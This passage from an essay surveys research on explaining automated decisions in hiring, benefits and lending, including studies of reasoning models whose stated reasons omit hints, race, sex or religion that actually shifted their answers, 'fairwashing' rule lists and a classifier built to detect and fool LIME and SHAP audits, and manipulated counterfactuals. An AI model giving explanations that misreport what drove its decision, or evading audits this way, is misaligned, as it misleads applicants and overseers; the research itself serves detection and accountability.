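Employers have always been able to hide prejudice, sometimes even from themselves. Vredenburgh notes that US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns because motives are so often opaque. A model is easier to test than a recruiter, but a biased model can affect applicants to every company that rents it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the vacancies he handles. Human discrimination is therefore a poor reason to scrutinise models less, though it is a good reason to scrutinise recruiters more closely.

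### Explanations that fix nothing

Explanations could also fail the people they are supposed to help. Edwards and Veale point to the existing European right to request one's own data, which takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use it effectively. Most people also lack legal aid. Even someone who obtains an explanation may find it useless for a challenge, because most bias is inadvertent and the disclosed weightings will not contain an instruction to discriminate. By the time a rejected applicant gets an explanation, the job has usually gone to somebody else. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right gives the illusion of a remedy. They compare it to online consent, which people give by accepting privacy policies they have not read.

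Free experts and explanations to public representatives would relieve part of the burden, but Vredenburgh accepts that neither would make an explanation sufficient by itself. Someone who knows why an authority refused her benefits still needs an appeals process to overturn the refusal. Vredenburgh also points out that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether they should appeal.

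In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. One would most expect to find such cases in discrimination. A company's overall figures can look balanced while its model marks down one woman because of how her name combines with the rest of her CV. The uneven scores that Roy and colleagues found for some pairs of Indian surnames may be examples or may be due to chance, and nobody yet knows how rare these cases are.

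Another objection is that accuracy matters more than intelligibility. Many patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, similarly consider it better to face the trade-offs openly than to embrace the "fool's gold" of explainable AI. Lazar answers that medicine is a special case. Researchers can establish in trials that a treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions are often absent in hiring. An employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it cannot easily check whether its model rejected the right people.

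A model's accuracy does not justify direct discrimination. If women in some trade stayed in their jobs slightly longer on average, a model that favoured women might predict better, but a man it marked down would still have lost points because of his sex. Accuracy is a stronger defence against claims of indirect discrimination, where it can be part of the employer's justification.

### When the model writes the justification

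Older scoring systems left people to find reasons for a score, but a language model can produce the reasons too. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri examine how this might affect disability benefits in the United States. Of 1,041,383 claims from one year, 36% succeeded initially and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably had to wait for benefits they were due. An agency might speed up decisions by scoring claims on how closely their wording resembles that of successful ones. Such a score comes without an intelligible rationale, and the agency might then have a chatbot trained on past rulings write an opinion supporting it.

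The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed that courts could accept opinions written by AI if expert judges cannot distinguish them from human ones. Pasquale and Malgieri disagree, mainly because the text would fit the result without revealing what led to it. A claimant could rebut such an opinion point by point without addressing the real reason for the refusal, and any bias in the scoring would stay hidden. They add that writing an opinion can change a judge's mind, as when she rereads a statute and finds it does not support her first impression. A tool that supplies arguments for that impression removes this opportunity to reconsider.

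Pasquale and Malgieri also rely on the claim that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding. That claim becomes harder to defend as models improve, but the main objection does not depend on it. A brilliant lawyer who had never seen the scoring system could write a persuasive opinion for any result it produced, but her opinion would not be evidence of how the system reached that result.

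A capable model asked to justify the driver's score of 38 would probably find the missing licence at once. The justification would be correct, but it would make the discrimination harder to discover, perhaps even for the company. The company could correct this only by deciding again. A recruiter would have to open the application, see that she has no licence, and refuse her for that reason, as he would refuse anyone else without one. Her lack of a licence would then be the reason for the decision as well as a justification for it.

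Pasquale and Malgieri conclude that authorities should never use automation to deny a claim that meets a very low threshold of plausibility. They would allow it for awarding benefits, since nobody could rationally contest an award. Regular audits and a general statement of how the system works would then replace individual reasons. This compromise is hard to apply to hiring, where places are limited, because a model that automatically awards interviews to the top twenty applicants in effect refuses everyone else.

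## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

If the company forwarded the payroll applicant the rationale that came with her score of 61, she would see her experience and her employment gap mentioned and naturally conclude that she was denied an interview because of the gap. She might be right, but the model could have produced the same rationale if her name or postcode had lowered the score. To find the real cause, she could rely on the model's own explanation, estimate statistically which parts of her CV mattered, or have the numbers inside the model inspected.

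An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. Herrera distinguishes faithfulness from truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The applicant's rationale is truthful, because she does have payroll experience and a gap. It is also plausible, since a recruiter might well worry about a gap, but it still may not report what produced the output.

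### Changing one detail and reading the explanation

If the tool asks for the score first, the rationale cannot have influenced it, because the model generates its text one token at a time. If the tool asks for reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the score. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought, and developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write a lot of it before they answer. This reasoning can contribute to the score and still omit a deciding factor, because the CV is also in the prompt, and the applicant's name can affect the score directly or bias the reasoning without appearing in it.

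*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual test with two candidates for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages but never their sex. The researchers then swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else. If skills and age had determined the choice, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned sex.

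The test thus changes one factor, checks whether the output moves, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the factor. Matton and colleagues turn this into a measure. They first calculate the causal effect of each factor, which is how far the probabilities of the model's answers shift when the factor changes:

effect of a factor = the average, over its alternative values, of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original question)

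*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the change does not affect the answers. The researchers then count how often the explanations imply that each factor mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies. It is close to 1 if the explanations mainly mention the factors with large effects, and negative if they mainly mention those with small effects.

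One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. The correlation between a factor's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it was −0.34, although this is very uncertain with so few factors. Part of the hidden influence probably came from safety training. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous, but when the researchers deleted the men's wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help. An unfaithful explanation can therefore hide a precaution against bias as well as bias itself.

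### Hints in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues published one of the first demonstrations of unfaithful explanations in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team took ambiguous questions from a test of social bias and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. Models then used these details to rationalise answers based on stereotypes.

Reasoning models also often leave out what influenced their answers, even though they write out much more of their reasoning. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* by planting hints in multiple-choice exam questions. If a hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the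 hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. One kind cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and was not clearly higher for larger ones.

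These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier rate, perhaps because his hints were more explicit or his definition of acknowledgement was broader. Grading the same responses with a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The results therefore cannot show how often a hiring tool leaves out something important.

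A more useful finding for the applicant is that references to the hint appear more often in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. Counting keywords, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. In 10,506 similar cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the hint was acknowledged only in the reasoning in 55.4% and in neither the reasoning nor the answer in 11.8%.

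The two-sentence rationale given with a score of 61 is part of the model's answer. If the vendor used a reasoning model and stored its reasoning, an expert should read that reasoning first, because it may mention factors that the rationale omits. But even if it doesn't mention the applicant's name, her name could still have affected the score.

### Race, sex and religion as the hidden factor

Experiments on hiring and lending are better evidence about discrimination than experiments that give a model hints about exam answers. A model can hardly use a hint without processing it as a reason to choose a particular answer, but a name on a CV could shift a decision slightly without the model ever processing it as a reason. In some of the hiring and lending experiments, the model's stated reasoning is much less faithful than in the exam experiments.

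Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. All the prompts warned against discrimination, which worked when the prompts were simple. But when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

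The researchers searched the written reasoning of three models for any mention of race or sex, first with keywords and then with another model, and found none. They also found no acknowledgment of either in the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, on the 63 CVs for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks suggest why a model's written reasoning may reveal less about its decision when it screens CVs than when it does harder tasks. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem, so the text has to contain much of what produced the answer. It can screen a CV without doing this, and it can easily find a respectable reason for accepting or rejecting the applicant. Training may also discourage models from citing race or sex, though their experiment did not test this.

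They had to guess in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes its reasoning.
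4. A statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor in the cases where the decision flipped.

The researchers call a factor an unverbalized bias if the flips go significantly more in one direction and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of them. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not.

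Seven models were tested on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, without mentioning gender or race in their stated reasons. Most effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose description did not mention languages, and two others approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone. Nobody had listed Spanish or formal tone as factors beforehand.

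An example from Claude Sonnet 4 shows why religion's influence on a loan decision is hard to notice. Researchers changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion. In one version, the model's reasoning treated the applicant's debts as too high for the income, and in the other, it treated good credit as outweighing the same debts. Neither version's reasoning cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion flipped the decision.

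A refused applicant who read that reasoning would find a correct figure and a sensible concern about it. Checking every statement would not help, because the model changed how much weight it gave to a true fact. The same could happen with the payroll applicant's gap. The model might treat eighteen months without an employer as serious in her case and as minor under a man's name, and the rationale would describe the gap accurately in both.

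Models openly discussed many factors that affected their decisions, such as how near a candidate lived. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by the company xAI, often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity. But Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as mentioned even if the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant. A model could therefore write that ethnicity played no part and be influenced by it anyway, and the influence would not be counted as hidden. That false reassurance would be worse for an applicant than no mention of ethnicity.

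The sizes of these effects also limit what they show about one person. If a model approves one group 3.7 points more often, most applicants would have got the same decision whichever group they belonged to. When two versions of a prompt that differ only in one factor get different decisions, that suggests the factor changed the decision. But the researchers ran each version only once, and some models give different answers to identical prompts. An expert would have to run both versions many times before drawing a conclusion about one applicant.

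### Whether some groups get poorer explanations

Even if no explanation is reliable, a model might give some people more detailed and respectful ones than others. Veldanda examined this in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), using 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in details such as the person's name, and five models explained the decision in both. Veldanda compared the explanations on measures including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, expressions of doubt and difficulty of language.

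All eight measures differed significantly, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Veldanda averaged the absolute differences, which are never negative, so almost any variation in wording produces a positive average. Two names from the same group would probably produce one too. The result shows that explanations change with the name, but not that one group regularly gets worse ones.

The signed differences are more informative, and they are mixed:

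| Comparison | Pairs | Average difference in length | Average difference in distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | 17.3 words longer | 1.25 more |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | 2.2 words shorter | 0.44 more |
| Older people compared with younger | 75 | 2.6 words shorter | 0.31 fewer |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | 14.2 words shorter | 1.55 fewer |

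Only the two differences for women and the difference in number of reasons for Muslims were statistically significant. The result for Muslims comes from only eight scenarios. Of the 25 signed comparisons Veldanda reports, 4 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. No human rated the explanations, and a longer explanation is not necessarily better.

The differences between models were clearer. Qwen3 32B's explanations for two people in the same situation differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several paragraphs. Telling it to ignore personal characteristics, or to be equally thorough with everyone, did not significantly reduce the difference. Any applicant who got such a short explanation would have reason to object, whether or not her group usually gets worse explanations.

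Veldanda's prompts also told the models the decision and asked them only to explain it. The models were therefore writing reasons for decisions they had not made, like the chatbot that Pasquale and Malgieri imagine defending a refusal of benefits. The study measures how evenly models write justifications, but it provides little evidence about whether they explain their own decisions faithfully.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated the effect of a name from the effect of the surrounding words. They wrote male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, with different names, titles and pronouns. They also added words such as "empathetic" to the female versions and words such as "decisive" to the male ones. Five older models then wrote rationales that stressed warmth more for women and drive more for men. But these differences largely followed the added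 words, and names, titles and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect.

The same models also estimated salaries, and their estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in every test. When the researchers used identical descriptions for both sexes, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters. A model can therefore give an even-handed rationale alongside an unequal salary. The bias ran the other way in the interview decisions that Karvonen and Marks studied, so whom a model favours in one task is not a reliable guide to whom it favours in another.

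### Estimating which parts of a CV mattered

Attribution methods don't ask the model for reasons. They alter the input many times, record the outputs, and estimate how much each part contributed. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe as fitting a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. If *f* is the complex model, *g* the simple one and *x* the applicant's CV, the methods choose *g* to minimise

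the sum over altered copies *x′* of [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² · π(*x′*) + Ω(*g*)

The squared term penalises differences between the outputs of *g* and *f*. The weight π makes copies that resemble the original CV count for more, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The main difference between LIME and SHAP is that LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

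For the payroll applicant, software could delete different passages of her CV, get a score for each copy, and fit a sum such as this invented one:

score ≈ 45 + 25 (payroll experience) − 9 (employment gap)

With both passages present, the sum is 61. This seems to answer her question about her own application, and unlike a rationale, it comes from observing the model's behaviour. But it holds only for CVs close to hers, and only as well as a simple sum can imitate the model. If the model treats a gap more harshly on a woman's CV, a simple sum can't represent that effect, because it depends on gap and sex together. Deleting passages also produces strange CVs, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats normal ones.

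Different attribution methods can give different answers about the same decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that whoever provides the explanation can choose the most convenient one. In its example, a bank prefers one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant either that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or that she would have got it with twice the income. Both statements could be true, but only the first would give her grounds to complain of discrimination.

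### Explanations built to look innocent

Before language models were in common use, researchers had already shown that companies could manufacture innocent explanations for discriminatory systems. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company facing a group of people who complain of unfair decisions and demand to know how it made them. The company can truthfully say that its model is too complicated to show them, and offer a short list of rules that reproduces most of its decisions. Many such lists exist, and the company can look for one that makes it appear fair. The researchers wrote an algorithm that searches for the list with the lowest value of

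(1 − β) · disagreement with the real model + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Raising β gives more weight to looking fair, and λ keeps the list short.

Researchers tested an algorithm that searches for rules that closely match a model's predictions but appear less discriminatory. The model used census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The algorithm found a list of rules that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but showed a difference of only 5.8 points. It did even better against individual complaints. For each of the 2,634 women tested who had received an unfavourable prediction, it could find rules that gave the same prediction while treating similar men and women identically.

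Slack and colleagues built a classifier to fool LIME and SHAP. It labelled defendants as high or low risk purely by race, but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, which look quite different from real people's data. Slack and colleagues report that the explanations did not flag race as an important feature for any of the people tested, although race decided every real case.

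Later work made these tricks look harder to catch. In the 2019 experiment, the innocent-looking rules fitted people outside the complaining group slightly less well, so the deception might have been exposed as more people complained. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also fit later decisions about other people, and even transfer to other models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the deception remains possible even when outsiders can see all the decisions, if they rely on explanations supplied afterwards. It also describes a 2025 technique that gives auditors and affected people systematically different information about the same system.

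These experiments used simple classifiers and tables of data, and they show what a dishonest company could do without showing that any company has done it. Deception takes less skill with a language model, because the company could tell the model in the prompt to mark down certain applicants and mention only their qualifications. Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions of this kind in 40 test cases. Their method detected the bias in 34 of them, because it compared the decisions on altered applications as well as reading the reasoning. The payroll applicant cannot make that comparison and has only the reasoning to go on.

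Comparing decisions is also vulnerable to fraud. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who pool their results on a model they can reach only over the internet, and warns that someone colluding with the provider could contribute invented numbers. It proposes that honest auditors give less weight to colleagues whose reports are inconsistent over time.

### Finding race and sex inside the model

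The remaining option is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates. The numbers are unlabeled, but a pattern across many of them may correspond to an idea such as "woman". Karvonen and Marks looked for such patterns in four open-weight models. They ran the models on short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes, and averaged the activations for each group. They then subtracted one group's average from the other's and rescaled the result to get what they call a direction, *u*. Multiplying each entry of any activation *v* by the matching entry of *u* and adding up the products gives how far *v* lies along that direction.

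They then removed the information while the model was deciding. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, the software replaces each activation with

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose activations average 3 along the sex direction for men and −1 for women. The midpoint is 1, so the software sets every candidate's activations to 1 along this direction and leaves everything else in the list unchanged. The researchers did this for both race and sex at every layer and every token.

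Removing these directions from the models cut the differences in interview rates between groups from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5 in every case, and usually to below 1. Written warnings against discrimination had failed in the same settings. The edit also worked when the CVs suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown, a mostly white one. This is good evidence that the directions capture something the models use, because the directions came from scenarios that had nothing to do with these colleges, and removing them still changed the decisions.

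The method lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by about one percentage point or less in three of the models, but by 3.7 points in the smallest, so the edit evidently affects more than how the model handles race and sex. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. They did not look for directions for age, disability or other ethnic groups. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so the developer of a rented model would have to apply it.

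Karvonen and Marks showed that information about race and sex affected these models' decisions on average, but they did not use the method to explain why one candidate failed. An expert could adapt it by scoring the payroll applicant's CV many times with the sex direction intact and many times with it removed. If her average rose from 61 to 72 with the direction removed, that would suggest that the model had lowered her score because of something it associates with women, even if that was a club or a college rather than her name. A test that only replaced her name would miss such signals.

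That would come closer to explaining her score than anything in the model's rationale. It would still be uncertain, because the edit might raise a score by disturbing something unrelated, and the expert would need to see how much it moved comparable men's scores. The test would also address only the question she asked. If her average stayed at 61, she could not conclude that the gap was responsible, because nobody would have looked for a direction that represents gaps or one that represents her age.

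## Why a true explanation may still give no way forward

Suppose a further test showed that the employment gap did lower the payroll applicant's score. She would have a true explanation but might still not know what to do. She cannot undo the eighteen-month gap. Adding a line to explain it might help, or something else in her CV might have kept her out of the first twenty anyway. For her next application, she needs to know what would have changed the result.

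### The smallest change that flips a decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and that producing them doesn't require interpreting the model's internals. The EU's highest court has since indicated that such information can help explain an automated decision.

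Software finds a counterfactual by searching. If *f* is the model, *x* the person's data and *y′* the desired output, it looks for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ · [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term measures how far the new output is from the desired output, *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The weight λ sets how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close to the real data. The software raises λ until the new output is close enough to *y′*.

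The changes that a counterfactual explanation suggests depend heavily on how it measures the distance between the original case and the altered one. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the closest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the search returned an implausible grade average of 5.3 and almost the same exam score. After the researchers adjusted the distance measure for how widely each feature varies, the search returned a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of about 33. Both results also changed the student's race to white.

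With a CV, it is even less clear what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues note that much the same search can fool image classifiers with alterations that people barely notice. Chen and Xiao reversed many comparisons by altering presentation alone, so the smallest change that gets a CV past a language model might likewise be to turn bullet points into paragraphs. That advice could be correct and useful to the applicant but have nothing to do with payroll.

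### From a different input to a possible action

A counterfactual may also describe something the person cannot do, such as being three years younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions. They look for the action *a* that minimises

cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *x* + *a* is the person's data after the action, +1 is the favourable decision, and the cost reflects how hard the action is for someone with data *x*. *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to that person. It excludes changing her age or losing a doctorate, but includes gaining one. Ustun and colleagues also suggest leaving out marital status, which people can change but should not have to for a loan.

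If the search finds that no action in the set works, this proves that the person has no recourse against that model. Ustun and colleagues studied data on 30,000 credit-card customers and found that adjusting one technical setting hardly affected a model's accuracy but left some people with no way to get approved. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which they suggest replacing with one that records only recent defaults.

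This proof works for linear models, which add up weighted features, but not for language models. Ustun and colleagues say that a local approximation of a more complex model might reveal changes that would help an applicant but could not prove that none exist. A company that uses a language model therefore can't use this method to prove that an applicant has no way to get a better result.

Even a feasible change may not be good advice, because changing one feature can change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, so she would qualify (85,000 + 5 × 28,000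 = 225,000) without the $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues would search using the person's data after all the consequences of an action, instead of just adding the change to the original data. This requires knowing how the features affect one another.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that advice can also change a decision without making the person better qualified. Ustun and colleagues point out that this may harm a borrower who then gets a loan she can't repay. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that such advice assumes the model will stay the same. The score the payroll applicant needs also depends on who else applies. Even if a score of 78 would have put her in the first twenty this time, it might not next month.

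### The family that fixes the wrong problem

A language model can give a correct reason for a refusal and still mislead the applicant about what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) illustrates this with an invented application for US public housing, in which a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again for owning a home.

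Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, with everything else held fixed, would turn the refusal into an approval. The person must still be asking for the same thing, so a student can't satisfy the test by applying for a different kind of grant. If *x* is the application, *D* the decision rule and Δ the cited facts that the person may change, the explanation is valid when

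there is an application *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ, and *D*(*y*) = allow

An explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from every set of facts that would be enough for a refusal by itself. The family's application has two such sets, one containing its assets and the other its home. The explanation fails because it covered only the assets. An explanation that cited both would pass, although the proceeds from selling the home might push the family's assets back over the limit.

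The experiment used seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources, and the other three decide eligibility for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent reasons, citing just one of them almost never gave the person a way forward. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact dealt with all of them.

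Arunkumar V compared several ways of detecting which of 141,750 explanations, written by 20 models, would fail. Each method was scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for the small models when a refusal had only one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when it had several. For refusals with several reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason, yet 37% of these would have left the person refused.

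Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked whether the reasons were correct. They approved 84% to 89% of the explanations and scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, though a weaker judge scored only 0.67. An agency that reviews its refusal letters for accuracy could therefore miss this failure entirely, but it would catch most cases if it asked a capable reviewer whether acting on the explanation would work.

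Stronger models wrote much better explanations. On refusals with several possible reasons, the five frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, gave a way forward in 92% to 99% of explanations, compared with 23% to 70% for the 11 smallest models. Performance fell as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Independent reasons for the refusal | 11 small open-weight models | 4 open-weight models with reasoning switched on | 5 frontier models |
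|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

All the open-weight models with much room to improve did better when told to name every rule behind the refusal. Asking three of the small models what the person should change made almost no difference, perhaps because they still picked one reason and gave advice about that.

These percentages are generous, because an explanation counts toward recourse validity if it cites the right facts, even if it never says what to do about them. Arunkumar V also had 13 models address the person directly, and applied the models' proposed changes exactly as written. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% of the same explanations were valid. This test left out the two frontier models with the best scores. The applications were synthetic, and no real applicants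 read the explanations, so the figures don't show how often people receive useless advice in practice.

Some applicants have no way forward. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals that had several reasons were based on something the applicant could not change, such as citizenship. A helpful letter would tell the applicant this, but Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

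### When no rule exists to check against

Every decision in this experiment came from exact rules that anyone could read, and the language models only wrote the explanations. Opacity therefore did not cause the family's second refusal. A housing officer with the regulations could have listed both obstacles. An agency can avoid the problem by computing every reason for a refusal from its rules and giving the model the list. Three small models that received such a list gave a way forward in 95% of cases on average.

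When the model itself decides, nobody can compute such a list. Even where written rules exist, a capable model can do much worse at giving a way forward without them. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open-weight model in the experiment, gave one in 97% of cases with the rules and 58% without them. In the housing cases, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. The small models varied, and some did better without the rules. The payroll tool has no complete rules to supply, because the prompt contains the employer's criteria but not whatever the model learned about gaps, names and postcodes.

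The remaining check is to make the suggested change and run the model again. When a model proposes its own counterfactual, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes submitting the altered text in a new session so that the original answer can't influence the new one. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual, and that when they did produce one, their later prediction often disagreed with it.

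*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are also better at suggesting edits that flip their own decisions. But one prompting method produced counterfactuals that were smaller and closer to human reasoning, and these were less likely to change the decision. A convincing suggestion is therefore not necessarily a faithful one, as is true of models' stated reasons in general. The logistics company could easily test a suggestion by rescoring the altered CV many times before sending the applicant any advice.

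A factor can contribute to a decision even if changing it alone would not reverse that decision. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes necessary factors from sufficient ones. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing other changeable information would preserve the output. Suppose the payroll applicant scored 61 and needed 70 to get an interview, and her name and her gap each lowered her score by 8 points. Changing either one alone would raise her score to 69, and changing both would raise it to 77. Neither factor is necessary for the refusal, so a search that changes one detail at a time and looks only at the decision would miss both.

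### When the deciding factor is a protected characteristic

Recourse is harder for the lorry driver than for the housing family. An English name would have got her an interview and the licence would not have, but nobody can reasonably ask her to change her name. The same applies even when a person could change a protected characteristic. An applicant could convert to another religion or hide her own, but an employer has no right to suggest it.

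The search that Ustun and colleagues designed would exclude race and sex from the possible actions. That is right for giving advice, but it means the advice can never reveal discrimination. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes counterfactual software in which the company chooses the features that may appear in explanations. If the company leaves out the sensitive ones, even with good intentions, the explanations will never reveal discrimination. A less scrupulous company could pick a harmless counterfactual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that this is often easy when several are available.

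Such advice can be true. Suppose the model would have given the payroll applicant a score of 78 if her application had carried a man's name, and a payroll certificate would also raise her score to 78. The company tells her about the certificate. She spends a year getting it, applies again and wins an interview. By the usual definition, her recourse has succeeded, but she needed an extra qualification to get the score a man would have got without it. The company's advice gave her no reason to suspect this.

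A group can face harder conditions for approval even when the model doesn't use the protected characteristic. Ustun and colleagues left sex out of a German credit model and still found differences in how much men and women with similar predicted risk had to change to be approved. In another experiment, they trained a model on data that included no borrowers under 35. The typical young adult rejected by that model had to move some feature by at least 66 percentile points to be approved, compared with 14 for a model trained on all ages.

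Comparing the advice given to different groups could expose some of this, but a dishonest company could design its model to pass the comparison. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) presents a loan model for which standard searches found that men and women needed similar changes to get approved. When the same search started from slightly altered data for the men, it found much smaller changes that would get them approved.

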